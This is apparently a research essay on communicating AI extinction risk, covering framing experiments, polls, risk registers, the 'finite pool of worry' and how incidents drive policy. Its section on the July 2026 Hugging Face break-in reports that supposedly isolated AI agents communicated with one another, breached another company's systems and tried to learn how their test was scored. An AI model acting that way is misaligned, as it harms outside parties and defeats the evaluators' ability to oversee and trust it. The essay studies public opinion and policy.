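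How a speaker defines AI may matter more than the choice of verbs. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, ran controlled experiments on 7,867 adults for *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), but all the messages it tested concerned bias. In a pilot with 250 people, describing AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data made them less likely to think of it as sentient. That description helps a campaigner explain why an algorithm treats black patients unfairly. It may be less helpful to someone warning about loss of control, because a process that finds patterns does not sound like something that could resist being switched off.

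### Company chiefs, a real incident and support for rules

Campaigners often quote the people who build AI, as ControlAI advises its supporters to do. Engagious, an American research firm, tested this approach in July 2026 on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. As they listened, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message. The first script used the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

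The informal poll of written arguments also suggests that appeals to authority may not work well. Its argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. One likely reason is that it gave the experts' typical figure as about 5 per cent, and many people had started with a higher one.

For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. But Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The incident probably helped, but this comparison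 cannot show how much.

Participants had supported all six proposed policies in the first round, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, an emergency off switch and stricter controls on chip exports. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to particular rules. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits America set for itself, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules.

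Engagious does not say how large its groups were or who paid for the work. The client's identity matters because Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side and called many of its arguments weak, and a client who wanted regulation would have had little reason to write its opponents a good script.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Most preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no restrictions. This result is more encouraging for advocates of testing and off switches than for those who want to prohibit superintelligence, although many of the latter have the more frightening message.

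A randomised experiment in May 2024 gives a better idea of how much a warning can increase support for regulation. Researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a mock news article on the dangers of AI, a similar article on its benefits, or, for the control group, only a short definition. The article on dangers covered subjects such as jobs, surveillance and schooling rather than extinction. On seven-point scales, it made people 0.8 points more pessimistic about AI's effects on daily life but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.2 points. The article on benefits made people more hopeful without reducing their support for regulation. The researchers removed people who rushed through either article but could not do the same for the control group, so the groups may have differed a little in patience.

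In an earlier experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), some participants read a single sentence about the dangers of AI that mentioned extinction. Afterwards 55 per cent of them supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who read a hopeful sentence and 58 per cent of those who read neither. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

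### Making a distant danger personal

Because an AI takeover seems remote, Trippenbach's team would talk about jobs and children instead. Another option is to show people what a distant danger would mean for their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built software that does this, described in *The As-If Machine* (2026), but they have not tried it on AI risk.

A user first answers questions about their own life. The software then writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts that life, and the user continues the story. When the user pauses, an AI model suggests the next few words, which the user can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, people spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

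The researchers compared these people with two other groups. One read a ready-made story on the same topic, and the other used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feels close, compared with a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
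| Feels close, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The software made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount, even to people who disliked AI, but it clearly increased policy support only for satellite security. The researchers had expected a larger effect for satellite security because the subject is less polarising. The second experiment also used a longer and more sensitive set of policy questions, which may explain part of the difference. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than people who knew a lot, much as newcomers did at Harvard.

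An AI takeover, like satellite security, is unfamiliar to most people, so the method might work for it. But how close a danger feels does not show how likely it is. The software can build a story around almost any event, and one of the researchers' demonstrations is set in a world where gravity stops working. A campaigner could use the method to make an unlikely danger feel imminent.

### Why the results seem to conflict

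As in the climate experiments, the researchers measured different things. Believing a warning, ranking the problem highly, supporting a policy and being willing to act do not always go together. A father might leave a talk convinced that there is a one-in-five chance of AI ending humanity, but still vote on the cost of housing because no candidate is offering to do anything about extinction. His views on policy might not change, because he already favoured an off switch, and the only petition he signs that year might be about chatbots at his daughter's school. Both groups would have measured him correctly, but the Existential Risk Observatory would count the talk as a success and Trippenbach and colleagues would count it as a failure.

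Worry about AI is already common. The Institute for Family Studies reports in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that 71 per cent of American voters think AI will be bad for society. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. None of the experiments tested whether a message could make people rank AI higher, so campaigners who need to raise its salience have little evidence to guide them.

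Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start with problems that people already rank highly. They argue that anger about chatbots and children could lead to independent audits, compulsory testing and legal liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that such a campaign might achieve only age limits.

ControlAI takes the opposite view. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, it argues that the main obstacle to an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) is that people do not know about the danger, and that campaigners should simply tell them. It reports that most of the legislators and journalists it reaches had never heard the problem explained in plain terms. This is a campaign's account of its own experience, with no comparison group, but it can be true even if Trippenbach's ranking is right. A legislator hearing the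 argument for the first time in a private meeting is more like the newcomers at Harvard than someone choosing between four slogans in an online survey.

Willingness to act is the hardest outcome to judge, because all these studies relied on what people said, and promises to march in Goldwert's climate study were a poor guide to action. In a better test for AI, researchers would randomly assign people a message about extinction, jobs, children or something unrelated, ask about their beliefs, how important the issue is to them and which policies they support, and then count how many write to a representative. They would also need to contact participants again a few weeks later.

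## Whether the three risks compete for attention

If a campaign persuades people to rank AI higher among the world's problems, they have to rank something else lower, which could be climate change or pandemics. People who work on AI's current harms, such as bias and fraud, have complained since 2023 that their subject is the one ranked lower. A few organisations already compare the big risks, and they disagree about where AI should rank.

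### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. A board of specialists now decides each year where to set the hands. At first the Clock covered only nuclear war. The Bulletin added climate change in 2007, and engineered biology and AI later. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been.

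The board explained its decision in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026). Three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was about to expire. Carbon dioxide in the air had reached 150 per cent of its preindustrial level while the US government fought renewable energy. In biology, the board listed mirror life, AI-aided design of germs, state weapons programmes and the decline of American public health, and thought the last was perhaps the most immediate worry. On AI, it wrote mostly about growing military use, the repeal of an American executive order on AI safety, and disinformation that makes every other threat harder to discuss.

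The board's main statement does not mention AI escaping human control. Shapira (2026), who thinks disaster is close, asked the physicist Daniel Holz, who chairs the board, why it did not treat rogue AI as the most urgent danger.

Other critics object to the whole exercise. The New Statesman (2023) noted that the clock's hands have never been further than 17 minutes from midnight, which it compared to scoring risk out of 100 and never going below 99. It also asked where the formal method was and whether anybody had peer-reviewed it. There isn't much of a method. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, described a long discussion that ends in agreement on a number, which he called "frankly arbitrary" (Gizmodo, 2022).

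A single number also doesn't show which danger has changed. If AI became more dangerous in a year when nuclear tensions eased, the hands might not move at all. So the Clock is nearly useless for comparing the three risks. It has one advantage as publicity, because newspapers that report the new setting usually have to mention all three.

### A survey of leaders and a government register

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks the risks separately. The Forum surveyed roughly 1,300 people in business, universities, government and charities in August and September 2025, asking them to rate the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7.

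| Risk | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24th | 3rd |
| Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |

AI rises further than any other risk between the short-term and long-term rankings. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as distant, or count them under other headings such as disinformation and war. Biological risks rank low over both periods, even though the respondents lived through a pandemic.

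The rankings depend heavily on the questions asked. When the Forum asked people to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4 per cent chose AI, which ranked it eighth. "Adverse outcomes of AI" can mean anything from lost jobs to extinction, and the survey puts an engineered plague in the same category as a nuclear missile. Business people made up 38 per cent of the sample, and everyone rated all 33 risks whether or not they knew anything about them. Respondents also answered almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

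The survey does contain one sign of competition. Every environmental risk received a lower two-year severity score than the year before, so concern fell in absolute terms as well as in rank. But leaders' concern does not seem to have shifted mainly to AI, since the largest increases in severity were for economic conflict between states and for an economic downturn.

National risk registers, which are written for emergency planners, use a stricter method. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, outside experts challenge it, and the government scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The government gives a pandemic from an unknown germ the highest impact score and puts its chance of happening within five years at 5 to 25 per cent. The scenario assumes that up to half the population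 falls ill.

AI and climate change have no such scores. The UK government calls them "chronic" risks, long-term problems that gradually erode security or prosperity, and covers them separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The main register includes only their sudden effects, such as heatwaves, floods, and cyberattacks that AI makes easier. A minister can therefore use the register to compare a pandemic with a power cut, but not with AI.

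"Chronic" describes warming well but is a poor fit for a sudden loss of control over an AI system, since the government defines an "acute" risk as a distinct event that needs an emergency response. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not promise that it would and pointed to a separate AI risk register, kept by the science department, which does include them. The most extreme scenarios would be hard to include anyway, because the government's method uses a reasonable worst case, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. That is sensible for planning hospital capacity, but it removes existential risk from the comparison before anybody has assessed it.

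### A finite pool of worry

The public may not be able to worry about every risk at once, even though experts can give every risk a high score in a survey. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) warned climate campaigners about this in a review of why warming frightened so few people. She wrote that more vivid warnings might work, but that as people worry more about one risk, they seem to worry less about others, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Researchers call this the finite pool of worry.

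Her main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers. They faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios, the second with a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. In each scenario they rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. The result is suggestive, but the farmers rated the same short list twice, and some may have lowered one score just to show that another now mattered more.

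COVID-19 provided a much larger test, because it gave billions of people a new and urgent worry within weeks. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compared answers from the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, their answers had not detectably changed. On the fourth, about the danger to their own families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55 per cent thought climate change was the bigger future threat to the world, and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

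People talked about climate change much less, however. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) covers every link that Facebook users in the United States shared. Before late March 2020, a median of 0.25 per cent of each day's links concerned climate change. Over the next four and a half months the figure was 0.05 per cent, a fall of 80 per cent. Sharing recovered for a while that autumn, when wildfires burned across the American West, and then dropped again.

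Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. Weber, a co-author, helped to show that her own hypothesis needed changing. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

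The question is not quite settled. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, describes the evidence as mixed, and some researchers have found that people worry less about the climate during armed conflicts. Climate change was also a familiar worry by 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that, after a year of school strikes and Australian fires, it had become a "permanent member" of the pool of worry for many British people. Concern about AI is newer, so a war or a recession might displace it more easily.

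Attention matters a great deal even if people stay just as worried, because a voter who still thinks warming is serious but has not heard it mentioned for six months is unlikely to press anyone to act on it.

### Do stories of extinction hide present harms?

Critics also fear that talk of extinction from AI makes people care less about the damage AI does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. They report the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

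Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

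Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the answers of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and they adjusted for the differences that so many tests would produce by chance.

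| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

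Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. Every group, including the one that had just read the extinction headlines, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. People expected present harms and a catastrophe to matter about equally if they happened.

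Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after the adjustment. The third experiment did not repeat it. But only the second had British participants, so Britons may react differently from Americans. On the whole, there is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people dismiss bias or job losses.

This kind of competition was also the least likely to show up. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate one highly without lowering their rating of another. Similarly, during the pandemic, people's worry about climate change held steady when researchers asked about it, but they brought it up less often themselves. The Zurich experiments did not ask participants to choose what to read next or what to complain about to a representative. In the University of Zurich's announcement of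 the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

### Officials, money and laws

The better version of the distraction argument is about governments' limited resources, not how ordinary people feel. A government has a few officials who understand AI, a limited budget and perhaps time for one AI bill in a session. If those officials spend a week on tests of whether AI models provide bioweapon instructions, they can't spend it on software that unfairly rejects job applicants. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects money and legislators' attention.

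The editors of *Nature* had taken a similar line that June, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee later agreed that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds a complaint from poorer countries that talk of humanity's future can leave wealthy people "ignorant of actual suffering", when misinformation has already done damage in Kenya and elsewhere.

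Some decisions in Britain fit the argument. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers answered that existing bodies were already handling present harms, and that an international meeting should take up dangers no country can manage alone. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A body created because of fears about advanced AI had therefore dropped a present harm. But ministers also wanted to please the new Trump administration, which disliked the subject, so fear of extinction was hardly the only cause.

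Most of the laws are evidence against competition for attention, because lawmakers addressed catastrophic risks alongside more immediate harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring and credit software as well as the most powerful models. In the autumn of 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe. Within weeks it passed another to protect children from companion chatbots.

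Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, jobs and democracy. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also higher after the spring of 2023 than just before it.

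This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in every subject connected with AI, and present harms might have received even more money and laws if warnings about extinction hadn't competed for attention. But if the competition had been strong, some of these figures should have fallen, and it is hard to find one that did.

Weber finds that people who worry about a danger tend to take one step against it and then stop, because the step relieves the worry. In the early 1990s, farmers who feared warming changed how they grew crops, changed how they sold them, or lobbied the government, but hardly any did more than one. This habit could make competition for attention worse among officials than among voters. Legislators who felt the same relief after passing one AI law might lose interest in a second, whichever kind came first.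 California's legislators did not lose interest, but one state is a small sample.

The dispute about distraction often stems from a disagreement about the size of the danger, which better evidence about budgets will not settle. Someone who gives AI a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody will think officials should already have shifted some of their time to preventing it, while someone who puts the chance near zero will consider even a small shift a waste.

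### Whether to link AI to climate change

If attention is limited, it might help to present AI and climate change as related problems. Spisak and colleagues recommend a similar approach, though they did not test it. They want campaigners to explain how pandemics, the loss of wildlife and extreme wealth are connected, so that each new crisis keeps people interested in the climate instead of distracting them from it.

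Linking AI to climate change appeals to AI campaigners because climate change is a familiar model and ranked above AI in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey. The link could also bring them experienced allies. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner who attended the UN's dialogue on AI in July 2026, reports that the loudest applause there went to a call to act on AI's effects on children, not to anything about bioweapons.

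The same campaigner admits that the comparison fails in some respects. Billions of people cause emissions, while only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen states matter for the most advanced AI, which may make AI easier to control. But the case for restraint is harder to make for AI, because its developers are openly pursuing large benefits, including some that nobody promised from coal, such as a cure for cancer.

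Linking warnings about AI to climate change is risky in the United States, because climate change divides the parties far more than superintelligence does. Some listeners are also tired of climate warnings. The 2023 extinction statement left out climate change, and no experiment has tested whether including it would have gained or lost support.

The electricity used by data centres links AI to climate change, whatever campaigners choose. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use roughly twice as much power by 2030, mainly because of AI. In a poll that September by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about four in ten Americans said they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, more than said so about meat production or air travel.

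Livestock causes more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and data centres of all kinds cause about one per cent at most, so the public has their order wrong. Many people will believe a campaigner who says that chatbots are a major cause of global warming, but the claim is exaggerated.

Local objections to data centres are less partisan than climate policy. Data Center Watch, an American research project, counted $64 billion worth of projects that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and found politicians of both parties among the opponents. Most opponents cited electricity bills, water and noise, so a Republican county commissioner can vote against a data centre without mentioning climate change.

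These objectors are useful allies for people who fear advanced AI, since a company that cannot build data centres cannot train larger models as quickly. The alliance may not last, because the two groups want different things. A developer can satisfy climate campaigners by running its data centre on wind or nuclear power, and neighbours by paying for the power lines and moving the fans, without making its AI any easier to control. More efficient chips would also divide the allies, because they use less electricity per calculation but make powerful AI cheaper to build.

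## Why incidents move people more than arguments

People who object to a data centre can point to a building site and a rising electricity bill, but for years people who warned about AI escaping human control had only arguments, laboratory tests and the names of those who agreed with them. In the summer of 2026, they could also point to a real incident. Political scientists already knew a good deal about how incidents affect policy.

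### How an incident becomes a law

John Kingdon drew on more than 200 interviews with people in and around the US government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists refine proposals for years, whether or not anybody is asking for them. A law becomes possible when a problem looks urgent, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable at the same time. Kingdon called this a policy window. It usually closes before anyone can design something new, so officials tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready.

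Disasters open many of these windows. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to worse harm, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. When everybody learns of it at once, nobody has time to prepare a reassuring account. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed a law the following year.

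A disaster alone often does not lead to lasting policy. Birkland found that earthquakes had produced more lasting policy than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for particular measures, while no comparable group had done so for hurricanes.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed, and expects a quick solution. People then learn what the solution would cost, become discouraged or bored, and turn to something else, usually before anyone has solved the problem. But the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm often continue after it fades.

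### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Like the campaigner who rated the letters above all his own work, many of the bioterrorism experts whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed felt that the crises of that autumn had made people much more willing to listen. But the letters came just after the attacks of 11 September, and the campaigners often spoke of the two together, so nobody can say what effect the letters would have had alone.

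The response to the anthrax attack seems to fit Kingdon's theory closely. In June 2001, D. A. Henderson's centre had run an exercise simulating a smallpox attack. That November the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American, although the attacker had used anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Henderson went to run a new preparedness office in the health department.

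Two larger laws followed. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines that had no commercial market. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 created an agency to help companies develop them, and in 2020 that agency helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. The agency is also a good example of Downs's point about institutions, because by then few Americans gave anthrax much thought.

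Spending on this scale strengthened the complaint that biodefence took money from work on more common diseases. In an open letter to the National Institutes of Health in 2005, more than 700 microbiologists also blamed biodefence for cuts to basic research. Some of the spending helped against natural outbreaks, but anthrax and smallpox would not have been high priorities if funding had been based on how many people each disease kills.

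The incident may also have called for a different remedy. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the threat came from inside biodefence, a field that then expanded rapidly and gave more people access to dangerous germs.

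An earlier attack had changed very little. In 1984 members of the Rajneesh cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. It was one of the largest biological attacks in American history. Nobody died, and health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. It became known as an attack only a year later, when the outbreak was no longer news.

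### What COVID-19 did for policy on engineered germs

COVID-19 killed millions of people and should have been the ideal focusing event for biosecurity. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress funded little of the plan, and in September 2023 let parts of the 2006 preparedness law expire.

Policy on engineered germs moved slowly and then reversed. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced tighter oversight of experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. In May 2025, a day before the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace them. His order also stopped federal funding for the riskiest of these experiments in countries such as China. Biosecurity experts had long wanted federally funded laboratories to be required to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. That requirement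 came from Biden's executive order on AI, not from a pandemic law.

It is hard to draw a lesson from the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because people still dispute where the virus came from. An escape from a laboratory would be a reason to control laboratories, and an origin in an animal market would be a reason to control the wildlife trade, so each side could use the pandemic to support what it already wanted.

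A much smaller set of incidents had led to faster action. In the summer of 2014, a government laboratory in Atlanta may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. Although nobody fell ill, the facts were undisputed. By October the government had paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and related viruses, a step that three years of argument over the bird-flu papers had not led to.

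### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

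The break-in fits most of Birkland's definition because it was sudden and suggested that worse could happen. But it injured nobody, and for weeks mostly specialists followed the story. It horrified many participants in the August test by Engagious, but most of them learned of it only from the test.

### A resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and were not saying so as a marketing stunt.

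Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported that the post drew more than 150 million views within two days. View counts can overstate the number of readers, since one person can account for several views. But she also noticed that colleagues who never cover technology were asking her about the apocalypse, and that the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her followers to take Coxon seriously.

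People still working at the companies then agreed with him in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence safe. His post drew 40 million views. Anna Wang, also of Anthropic, wrote that such fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his shares in the company for a one per cent better chance of everyone surviving.

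By the next evening, Coxon had told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was less afraid of current models than of companies using AI to make AI more intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. A few days later, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that some colleagues had looked at buying rural property.

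Almost none of these arguments was new. Hinton had been giving similar warnings since 2023, and critics complained that Coxon offered no proof. But a resignation is an event, with a date and a person for television to interview, and a person gives up more by resigning than by signing a statement. Still, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety, the story stayed largely within the technology press.

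Forlini suggests that the break-in prepared the audience for Coxon by giving people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. She also mentions growing worries about jobs and data centres. This is plausible, and a heatwave gave James Hansen similar help in 1988. However, a serving head of research agreed with Coxon the same night, and Leike had no such support, so the break-in may not explain all of the difference in how their warnings were received.

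### Did the public change its mind?

If the break-in and the resignation changed what people believe, polls from before and after should differ, but the pollsters mostly asked different questions. YouGov asked the same question about "the end of the human race on Earth" in April 2023, in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs) and in spring 2026 (full results in YouGov, 2026). YouGov (2025) asked respondents to a Yahoo poll how likely various predictions about AI were to come true. Three polls followed Coxon's post: first one for Politico, then the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and then an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

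| Date | What pollsters asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | The same | 36% |
| 23–27 October 2025 | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | Concern about "the end of the human race", as in 2023 | 45% |
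| 13–15 September 2026 (Politico) | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Published 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Published 8 October 2026 (AP-NORC) | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast" |

Whether fear appears to have risen after the events of the summer depends on how one counts people who see a "moderate" risk of disaster, since they need not think disaster likely. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent called disaster almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Together they make up 63 per cent, 10 points more than the 53 per cent from October 2025. Without the last group the total is 37 per cent, and fear appears to have fallen by 16 points.

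The Yahoo poll also suggests that many people hold no firm view. 63 per cent of respondents thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Allowing for rounding, at least 23 per cent must have called both likely. The question offered no "not sure" option. When YouGov asked in April 2026 about the end of the human race, 18 per cent chose that answer.

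Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide. In YouGov's polls, concern was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, after three years that included the extinction statement, a bestselling book and many paid videos. It dipped in between, but YouGov (2025) reported that it was already recovering in 2025, well before the break-in. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good also dipped and recovered, from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026.

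The one big jump in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 to 52 per cent. The share was still 52 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026). ChatGPT came out only about two weeks before the 2022 survey and became widely known over the following months. The open letters appeared in those months too, but far more people had tried or heard of ChatGPT.

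In September, 53 per cent of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Hugging Face break-in hadn't changed anyone's daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting this result. But even after the break-in, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and only 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

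Fear does seem to have grown on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. When the question was repeated in September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives. Because this period covers more than three years, some of the liberal increase may have come before the summer.

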